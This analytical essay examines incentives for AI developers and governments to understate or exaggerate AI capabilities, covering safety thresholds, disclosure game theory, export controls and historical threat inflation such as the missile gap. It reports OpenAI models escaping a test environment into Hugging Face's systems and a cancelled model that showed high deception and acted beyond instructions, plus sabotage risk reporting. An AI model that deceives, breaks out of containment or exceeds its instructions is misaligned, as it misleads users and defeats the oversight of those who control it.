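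OpenAI handled uncertainty about the same model in opposite ways. In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's safety report, OpenAI explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level in hacking, but applied that label as a precaution because it couldn't rule it out. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it concluded that the model fell short. The precautionary label was relatively easy to accept, since OpenAI already had safeguards against hackers and was glad to advertise a strong programming model. A finding of long-range autonomy would have required more safeguards. This is what one would expect from a company that reads its rules in its own favour. OpenAI may still have been right about the model's autonomy, because the model scored below the level OpenAI was looking for in its tests.

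A company can also rewrite a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the speed of improvement, which is much harder to double. Five days later it announced Mythos Preview, which it said had made its staff four times as productive. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic might have had to admit that it had crossed the threshold. But there is a good technical reason for using the speed of improvement, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still be limited by the same number of chips. Anthropic said that the change didn't significantly alter the policy's substance, and it published the old and new wording side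 by side.

Anthropic has sometimes instead relaxed the requirements that apply once a model crosses a threshold. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for models above one of its thresholds, removing the requirement to protect them against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics quoted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong discussion, saw the larger rewrite of February 2026 as a breach of trust. One wrote that Anthropic employees had always described the policy to them as an explicit commitment.

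### Testing late, testing lightly and keeping a model inside

A developer that tests a model late can use or sell it for a while before finding capabilities that would trigger stricter rules, and one that tests lightly may never find them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, so the scores may have been too low. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had much effect on safety, and it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. These small lapses show that a company's measurement of what its model can do depends on how much effort it puts into testing, which outsiders can't easily see.

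Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties the main assessment to a new model's first release outside the company. Google assesses a later version again only if it judges that the version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for releasing it. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical levels to give early warning. When a model reaches one, Google may move the threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but it also allows the people who would have to act on an alert to decide that it came too soon.

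A developer can avoid some duties altogether by keeping a model in-house. For models that could help criminals, Google requires measures against misuse only when it releases them, not while its own staff use them. This is plausible reasoning, since criminals can't get help from a model they can't access. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use in some cases, where the risk is that a model escapes human oversight. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A developer that kept such a model in-house would avoid questions from the public and could still use it to speed up its own research.

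Anthropic has weakened its own incentive to understate. Under its policy before the February 2026 rewrite, if a model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic had to explain how the model might act against its makers and what it had done to prevent this. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It owes that report whatever it concludes about the threshold, so it gains much less by concluding that a model falls short.

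### What companies tell legislators

Companies can also try to keep a threshold out of the law by arguing that the danger is remote. In 2022, European officials were considering rules that might have treated GPT-3 as a high-risk system. OpenAI told them that it was not one in itself, Time magazine reported the next year. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to US senators that a new agency license AI above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

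By 2025 OpenAI had far more revenue to lose from a delay, so the change suited its interests. The change also came after a new administration took office in Washington, and Altman's argument was mainly about competition with China. Someone can oppose a licence without claiming that the models are weak. In the same years, Altman was telling investors and the public that AGI was close, which would have made it harder to persuade senators that there was nothing to regulate.

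In 2026 OpenAI's lobbying has moved in the opposite direction. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly and require safety and security measures from frontier developers. In it, OpenAI admits that its models broke out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another OpenAI policy statement calls for international agreement on when development should slow or stop, even if that means forgoing more capable models. OpenAI might gain if such rules also bound its rivals, and it wants the frontier companies to begin writing the standards, with or without governments. But a company playing down the danger to avoid regulation would be unlikely to disclose the breakout or call for these limits.

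### The models that Washington withdrew

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The legal publication Just Security notes that the order called the framework voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

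Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and notes that the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5, which had gone on general sale three days earlier, and the related Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic said the government was worried about reported jailbreaks, ways of getting round the models' safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, DW reported, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

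According to the Cato Institute (2026), Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials beforehand and been assured it was safe. The government then acted on verbal evidence, with no reported expert evaluation. A Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action arbitrary because it wasn't based on formal tests or agreed thresholds, and said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of Anthropic.

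Other developers could take this as a reason to say less, because a jailbreak would probably have alarmed officials much less if Anthropic had not warned in April about its Mythos models' hacking ability. The threat of a ban also changes the earlier calculation. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold might cost a developer $1 billion in lost sales instead of $200 million, and the developer expects to lose at most $500 million by staying silent, it has a financial reason to stay silent even when it is certain the model has crossed the threshold.

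A developer could also reasonably draw the opposite lesson, that it should involve officials more closely before a launch so that less surprises them afterwards. The government acted because somebody reported a weakness after the release, and silence about the model's abilities wouldn't have hidden that weakness. OpenAI did something like this two weeks later. Under pressure from the administration, it initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted, although it said it didn't believe this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

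The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary scheme had in practice made approval compulsory. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* said that by August the administration had reportedly settled the framework but not published it. A company that doesn't know where a threshold is can't stay just under it or interpret it narrowly. It also can't predict the consequences of an honest report.

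The best evidence about candour after June is OpenAI's conduct. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). So the treatment of Anthropic did not frighten OpenAI, its main rival, into silence. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and might have expected officials to learn about Astra anyway. A developer that the June order did frighten would have published nothing, so outsiders could not tell that it was withholding anything.

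### Findings that companies made against themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared thresholds crossed without proof. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make biological weapons. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has, out of caution, treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence. By the simple arithmetic above, a developer that thought a crossing unlikely would declare one only if declaring did it little harm, if it expected an accident to do it great harm, or if it cared about harm to other people.

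Astra is the most burdensome case so far. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

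Not all of that disruption came from the finding. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part, and OpenAI would presumably have tightened its security anyway. Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI judged its new safeguards sufficient and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, and then as the first to reach the Critical level. If a company can cross a threshold and still launch within a month, it has only a weak reason to understate its model's capabilities, and the rating may even help to sell the model.

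GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

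OpenAI's own tests produced this result, and a company determined to find its models safe could have explained it away. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so it is less clear that the company would have published the finding unprompted. The loss was also temporary. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The problem was the model's behaviour, not how capable it was, and customers have reasons of their own to avoid an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A well-behaved model that was too capable to release would put a developer under more pressure, because customers would want to buy it.

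## Telling rivals about progress or hiding it

When a developer reports that its model has crossed a threshold, the news can discourage competitors, who may decide that the race is lost and spend their money elsewhere. It can also make them hurry, because it shows that the advance is possible or because they fear losing a market they could still win. A company therefore has a reason to announce its progress, and perhaps exaggerate it, if it expects competitors to give up, and a reason to keep quiet if it expects them to hurry.

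Whether news of progress encourages or discourages a rival depends mainly on whether the rival can still catch up. Ding's model of safety warnings assumes that it can, though he notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage it. Ding describes two other papers from 2026 that study discouragement. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress makes a rival stop its research. Shao, Wu and Zhang look at milestones that show both that a goal is feasible and that the firm's lead has grown. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the growing lead discourages rivals more than the evidence of feasibility encourages them.

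### When a lead puts competitors off

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, showed that news of a rival's first breakthrough can make one firm work less and another work harder. In the model, two firms compete for a patent that takes two breakthroughs. Each firm continually chooses how hard to work, and extra effort makes a breakthrough more likely but gets steadily more expensive. If the firms can see each other's progress, a firm without a breakthrough works less once its rival has one, because it is now less likely to win. A firm that already has its first breakthrough works harder when its rival draws level. If future profits count as much as present ones, Kocourek's equations imply that the firm left behind cuts its effort by about 30 per cent, while the firm that loses its lead raises its effort by about 76 per cent.

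Kocourek then supposes that progress is secret, but that a firm can prove it has made a breakthrough without revealing how. A technology company might release a video of a working prototype, as Samsung did with its folding phone. If the research is very hard, a firm with a breakthrough reveals it at once, because its rival will probably be stuck for a long time and will be discouraged by the news. If the research is easy, the firm never reveals it, because the rival will soon catch up and would then work harder if it knew about the firm's breakthrough. When the difficulty is in between, each firm would rather wait for the other to reveal a breakthrough first. Once one has done so, the other keeps its own breakthrough secret permanently, since announcing it would only make the leader work harder.

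Drug companies seem to behave somewhat like this. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, used data on individual clinical trials to study how companies respond when a competitor discloses the start of an early trial. Disclosures by strong competitors deterred companies from investing in the same area of treatment, while disclosures by weak ones encouraged them to invest. A weak competitor's trial presumably suggests that the area is promising without posing much of a threat.

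The leading AI developers are usually too close together for a lead to look decisive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not far behind Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, for instance, and the first company to build transformative AI would have no patent to stop the others from building it too. News of a lead is more likely to discourage a smaller company that is deciding whether to build a frontier model. Recursive self-improvement could change this if it made a lead permanent, but rivals who expected that might hurry more while they still had a chance to catch up.

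News of success can also help a competitor that learns nothing about the method. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) discusses a model by Choi in which nobody knows how hard the first stage of a project is. When one firm completes it, the other learns that the stage is easier than it might have been. Choi assumed that firms couldn't hide their success. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that when firms can hide it, very strong rewards for winning can discourage them from disclosing breakthroughs along the way. Investors expect AGI to be worth an enormous amount to whoever builds it first, so AI companies are likely to be fairly secretive about how they make progress, even while they boast about how much they have made.

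### How a warning can speed up a rival

A developer that wants to hide its progress may have to hide a danger too. If it warns that its model can break into widely used software, defenders learn that they need to repair the software, but competitors also learn that such a model exists. Ding models what happens when a laboratory has to weigh these two effects.

Laboratory A knows whether its research is advanced, whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and how much reporting that evidence would hurt it. Its rival, Laboratory B, knows none of this. A can issue a warning only if it has the evidence. In the warning, A proves that the danger is real but doesn't disclose how advanced its research is. B sees whether A issues a warning and then either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

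In Ding's numerical example, B gains 10 from accelerating if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Accelerating also reduces B's payoff by 3, or by 6 once a warning has confirmed the danger, because an accident would hurt B too. After a warning, B therefore accelerates only if it thinks A is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories make 70 per cent of the dangerous findings, so B would accelerate after every warning if laboratories reported everything they found.

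But they don't report everything. A warning brings A a return of 4 from defenders' repairs and any outside reward, such as publicity. The cost of reporting ranges from 0 to 12. If B accelerates, an advanced A loses 3 and a less advanced A loses only 1, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose. Let x be the probability that B accelerates after a warning. An advanced laboratory reports when its cost is below 4 − 3x, and a less advanced one when its cost is below 4 − x.

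If B always accelerated, advanced laboratories would report only at costs below 1 and the others at costs below 3. Only about 44 per cent of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, which is too few to make accelerating worthwhile. If B never accelerated, all laboratories would report equally often, 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced ones, and B would want to accelerate after all. The two sides' choices are consistent only when B is indifferent, so that exactly 60 per cent of warnings come from advanced laboratories:

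0.7(4 − 3x) / [0.7(4 − 3x) + 0.3(4 − x)] = 0.6.

This gives x = 0.6061, so B accelerates after 60.61 per cent of warnings. Advanced laboratories report 18.18 per cent of their dangerous findings and the others report 28.28 per cent. A laboratory with a reporting cost of 3 will report a danger if it is behind but not if it is advanced, even with the same evidence.

Ding also works out what happens if the return from reporting rises to 7, and what happens if A can warn defenders confidentially.

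| | Public warnings only, return of 4 | Public warnings only, return of 7 | Public or confidential warnings, public return of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that advanced laboratories report | 18.18% | 33.33% | 31.25% |
| Dangerous findings that other laboratories report | 28.28% | 50.00% | 32.64% |
| Share of public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60.00% | 60.87% | 60.00% |
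| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
| Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

The risk of an accident in this example is 3.6 per cent without any warnings. Raising the reward makes laboratories report more of what they find, but it also makes the rival accelerate more often. At a return of 7, the warnings do more harm than good. This can't happen in the model if A's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt A, because A wouldn't give anything up to issue a warning that it expected to make an accident more likely.

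Confidential reporting helps because it gives advanced laboratories an alternative to silence. In the example, a confidential warning reaches fewer defenders, so it is worth 3.75 to A instead of 4. If B accelerates after a share x of public warnings, an advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids an expected loss of 3x. If x were more than 8.33 per cent, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would have no reason to accelerate after the remaining public warnings. At 8.33 per cent, about two thirds of the advanced laboratories that report still do so publicly.

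These percentages come from a model whose inputs Ding chose for illustration. Nobody has measured how many dangerous findings real laboratories withhold. The conclusion that advanced laboratories stay silent more often depends on B still being able to catch up and on A losing more from B's acceleration if A is advanced. It doesn't depend on reporting costs being spread evenly from 0 to 12. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 60 per cent only because B's cost of accelerating is fixed and known. If that cost varied from rival to rival, a higher reward would raise the share somewhat.

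The assumption that a warning reveals nothing directly about a model's capabilities fits AI companies least well. Anthropic published benchmark scores along with its warning about Mythos Preview, so OpenAI had little need to infer Anthropic's progress from the warning. A week later, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its models for cybersecurity work, but the programme had existed since February, and giving defenders better tools isn't the kind of acceleration Ding means. Ding says that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

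In the model, the confidential channel works only because the rival never hears about the report. In September 2026, OpenAI heard a rumour about its main competitor, and a rumour is much less secure than a confidential report.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

On 1 September, OpenAI heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company set a new internal model to work that day on every Millennium Prize problem still open. At the peak, about 10,000 copies of the model were working on Navier–Stokes, and by 5 September they had solved it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Sam Altman said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI executives put the cost in the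 millions of dollars.

The rumour about Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was wrong, or at least exaggerated. They had solved a version of a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says the rumour led it to believe they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It says it learned otherwise only when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement, after finishing its own proof.

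News of a lead can encourage competitors, as it seems to have done when OpenAI worked on Navier–Stokes despite thinking somebody else had already solved it. The rumour seems to have had the same effect as success in Choi's model, by suggesting that AI could now solve such problems. OpenAI could also gain by coming second, because a second proof would show investors and customers that its model was as good as Anthropic's.

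The rumour may not fully explain why OpenAI started when it did. OpenAI also says that its internal model, in training since 28 August, had just made a large advance on the company's benchmarks, so it might well have tried the same problems a few weeks later anyway. The company used computing power to work on mathematics with a model it already had, which isn't evidence that it trained its next model any faster or took more risks with it.

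Buckmaster thinks OpenAI learned more than the fact that someone had succeeded. According to Scientific American, he alleges that rumours of the pair's method reached OpenAI before they could publish. OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. If Buckmaster is right, leaked know-how partly explains the episode, which makes it weaker evidence that news of success is enough to spur a rival.

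### Competing with models that outsiders can't see

OpenAI's proof also informed competitors about its progress, because the AI that found it was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which OpenAI had released only five days before it announced the result. A computer-checked proof is close to the ideal disclosure in Kocourek's model, because anyone can confirm that it is correct without learning how OpenAI trained the AI. OpenAI said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. If it also hoped to discourage Anthropic's mathematicians, it failed, since Alpöge went on to prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude by November.

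A company's best model may be unreleased for reasons other than secrecy. OpenAI's best model was still in training, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Whatever the reason, competitors can't tell from the products on sale how far ahead a company is, so they have to guess.

Secrecy doesn't necessarily keep rivals calm. In Kocourek's model, a firm that hears nothing from its rival grows steadily more convinced that the rival has made its first breakthrough. It never becomes certain, because a rival that had made one long ago would probably have won by now. As this suspicion grows, a firm without a breakthrough gradually reduces its effort, while a firm with one works steadily harder.

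*Chasing Contests* (2024) considers a leader that tends to put off work while a rival tries to catch up. When the rival's breakthroughs are public, the leader can put off work until it hears of one. When they are secret, the leader starts working sooner than it would if it knew the rival was still far behind, but later than if it knew the rival had made a breakthrough. Secrecy therefore makes the leader work harder in some races and less hard in others.

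Greater effort matters most to everyone else when it reduces safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can build powerful AI sooner by taking fewer precautions. In their model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, and even about their own.

Suppose two teams are racing to build AI, and each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each chooses a level of safety, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher score, its ability minus its safety level, builds the AI, and the probability that it avoids a disaster equals its safety level. Each team thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, where the benefit of a little more safety just balances the greater risk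 of losing, so the chance of disaster is one half.

Now suppose both abilities are public. The leading team lowers its safety level to the size of its lead, since the other team then can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. A team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which makes disaster 90 per cent likely. If its lead is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds, compared with one half when nobody knew anything. Information makes this race more dangerous whenever the lead is smaller than 0.5, which happens three times in four.

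If frontier developers are as close together as they appear, these results suggest that accurate information about one another's progress could make them less careful. But real competitors can be badly wrong about each other, while the example covers only uncertainty. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that an actor that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in its own and too little in safety. Accurate information would reduce that danger. OpenAI overestimated Alpöge and Buckmaster for several days in September. The result was a proof, but a similar mistake about a rival's next model could lead a company to cut short its safety tests.

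### OpenAI's record of its own progress

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI revealed much more about its position than its competitors had learned from any rumour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text before it is trained further to be a useful assistant. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts better. OpenAI calculated it on part of its own source code that it had withheld from the training data. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, says that OpenAI had never disclosed these figures before and gives GPT-3.5's log-perplexity as about 0.99.

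The figures cover 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which they left out of their calculation.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought this mattered less than the urgent need for industry-wide safety measures. Pachocki proposed log-perplexity as a metric on which developers could base common standards. KIberblick notes that Dario Amodei had called in September for AI companies to slow down together, but that this left open how anyone would measure their speed.

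Competitors may have learned more from the shape of the curve than from any one number. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the publication "great and rare transparency" and took it as support from inside a closed laboratory for the view that pretraining still yields improvements. A competitor that was unsure whether to spend more on pretraining now has a reason to do so. Here again, rivals learn that an approach works, and this could speed up the companies that Pachocki wants to slow down together.

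The figures are less useful for measuring how far a competitor is from OpenAI. Other companies can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that scores also depend on each company's data and on how its models divide text into tokens. Outsiders can't check the figures either. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

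A shared limit on AI progress would need disclosures of this sort, even though information made the race more dangerous in the example with two teams, which had no agreement to keep. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study companies that would be better off if all of them slowed down but can't immediately see whether one is cheating. Suppose two companies agree to develop AI at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed for eight months before the other notices. The cheater gains a lead equal to four months of full-speed work. The other company can then speed up too, but matching the cheater's speed won't close the gap. A cheater gains more the longer it goes unnoticed, so companies can benefit from committing in advance to reveal their internal progress before they release anything.

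Measuring log-perplexity would reveal only some of the cheating. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being nearly three years apart, because OpenAI improved its models in that period mostly through training after pretraining. A company could therefore stay within a log-perplexity limit and still make its models far more capable.

OpenAI's timing allows a less generous reading of its motives. It published no such figures while the curve was almost flat, and released them once the curve had turned sharply in its favour and ended with an unreleased model ahead of everything OpenAI sells. A company trying to impress investors or discourage smaller rivals would have chosen the same moment, and OpenAI may have given up little by publishing a flattering curve. But faster progress is also a good reason to want limits sooner, so the timing can't show which motive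 mattered more.

On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. In Kocourek's model neither would, because once one firm has revealed its progress, a rival that has caught up benefits if the leader believes it is still ahead. Anthropic and Google would have a reason to publish if they thought that an agreement to slow down was possible and that OpenAI would comply only if it could see their progress too.

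## Why governments talk up the race

Governments can spend public money or change the law based on what they believe about the AI race, so officials who want that money or those laws have a reason to say that AGI is near, or that a foreign rival is about to reach it first. Political scientists call it threat inflation when officials present a danger as greater or closer than the evidence supports.

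### What officials gain

A defence ministry that wants more computing power has to compete with other demands on the budget, and legislators find its request harder to refuse if a rival seems close behind. Fear of a rival can also defeat regulation. If a safety rule would delay American models by three months, its opponents can argue that the delay would help China.

Export controls depend on the same fear. In 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. It then asked the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines for producing such chips, to give up sales too. Allies are unlikely to do so to slow a country they think has no chance of catching up.

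National prestige also tempts leaders to do the opposite and exaggerate their country's lead, because they like to tell voters that they are winning. The same official may therefore call the lead huge when taking credit for it and fragile when asking for money.

An official can also exaggerate a threat without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an analyst thinks China's models are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 months behind America's. If the analyst reports a lag of ten months, people will blame the analyst for complacency if the true lag is two months, but hardly anyone will mind if it is 18. If each month of underestimating China harms the analyst nine times as much as each month of overestimating it, the analyst's best report is two months, even though their average estimate is ten. A report of two months has only a one in ten chance of being too long.

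### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. The Soviet Union tested the first ICBM in August 1957, and that October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he later boasted that the country was making rockets like sausages. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, recalled asking how he could say this when they had only a few. Khrushchev replied that what mattered was that the Americans believed it. The R-7 missile was a poor weapon. Crews needed many hours to prepare it for launch and couldn't keep it fuelled, and its launch sites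 were enormous and expensive. The Soviet government built very few of them and waited for a better design.

American institutions also produced inflated figures. In November 1957 a panel of outside experts, the Gaither committee, urged President Eisenhower to spend about $44 billion over five years on missiles, shelters and other defences. Its secret report reached the newspapers within weeks. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet factories could supply 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962 if their government chose to make the effort. Politicians repeated such figures as though they were forecasts.

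| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected or believed to be in place in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500, in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | Air Force 200, CIA 150, Army and Navy 50 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25, though the Air Force said about 50 |
| Later count | Four launchers at Plesetsk, the only operational ICBM base |

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBMs and had the most to gain from them, since it would operate America's own. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. High estimates also brought contracts to missile manufacturers and gave the Democrats an issue for the 1960 election, in which John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the country fall behind.

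Kennedy had an incentive to exaggerate, but he may have believed what he said, because in 1960 officials still estimated that the Soviet Union would have 50 to 200 missiles the following year. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no large build-up. But the planes had covered only part of the country, and he didn't want to reveal what they had photographed. Soon after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. By September 1961 satellite photographs had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25. The United States by then had dozens of ICBMs and nearly 100 missiles on submarines, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

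Khrushchev was bluffing from a weak position, hoping to deter an attack and frighten the West over Berlin without paying for a large missile force. The bluff could last only while nobody could count his missiles. The American organisations that exaggerated Soviet strength were on the stronger side, and they would have had reason to assume the worst even if he had said nothing. Satellites ended the bluff at once, but the exaggeration faded more slowly, and in September 1961 the Air Force's estimate of Soviet missiles was still at least twice everyone else's.

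The two errors also seemed to confirm each other. An American who read Khrushchev's boast and then an Air Force estimate might have taken them for independent evidence, though neither came from anyone who both knew the number of missiles and was willing to give it. The bluff eventually hurt Khrushchev, because it helped to justify an American build-up that left him further behind. He probably sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for that weakness.

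### From a Manhattan Project to "super intelligence"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It also asked Congress to let the government sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. According to AI News' *US eyes AGI breakthrough in escalating China tech rivalry*, the report proposed export controls and restrictions on humanoid robots.

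The commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" in important new technologies in general, not in AGI specifically. The full sentence, quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, adds that which country leads depends on the technology. Critics objected that the commission had hardly any evidence that China was racing towards AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. Helberg argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That is a reasonable reading of history, and Palantir would profit if the government acted on it.

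Congress didn't create the programme, but the Trump administration adopted much of the language. It titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research in government laboratories, and the president's order compared it in urgency to the Manhattan Project. In December, another order criticised state AI laws, partly on the ground that America was in a race with its adversaries.

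By September 2026 President Trump was using the race with China to reject calls for an AI slowdown. Some of the industry's chief executives had made those calls after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. On 13 September Trump said he worried about losing America's edge over China and that winning would help to deal with AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he posted, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (The New Daily, *Trump*, 2026).

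On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the American government would now call AI "super intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, points out that the new name comes from the AI labs, which normally use it for a future AI far more capable than any person. Applying it to everything from a chatbot upwards therefore overstates the technology by definition. Four days later Trump said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", and that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also refused to work with China on AI, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

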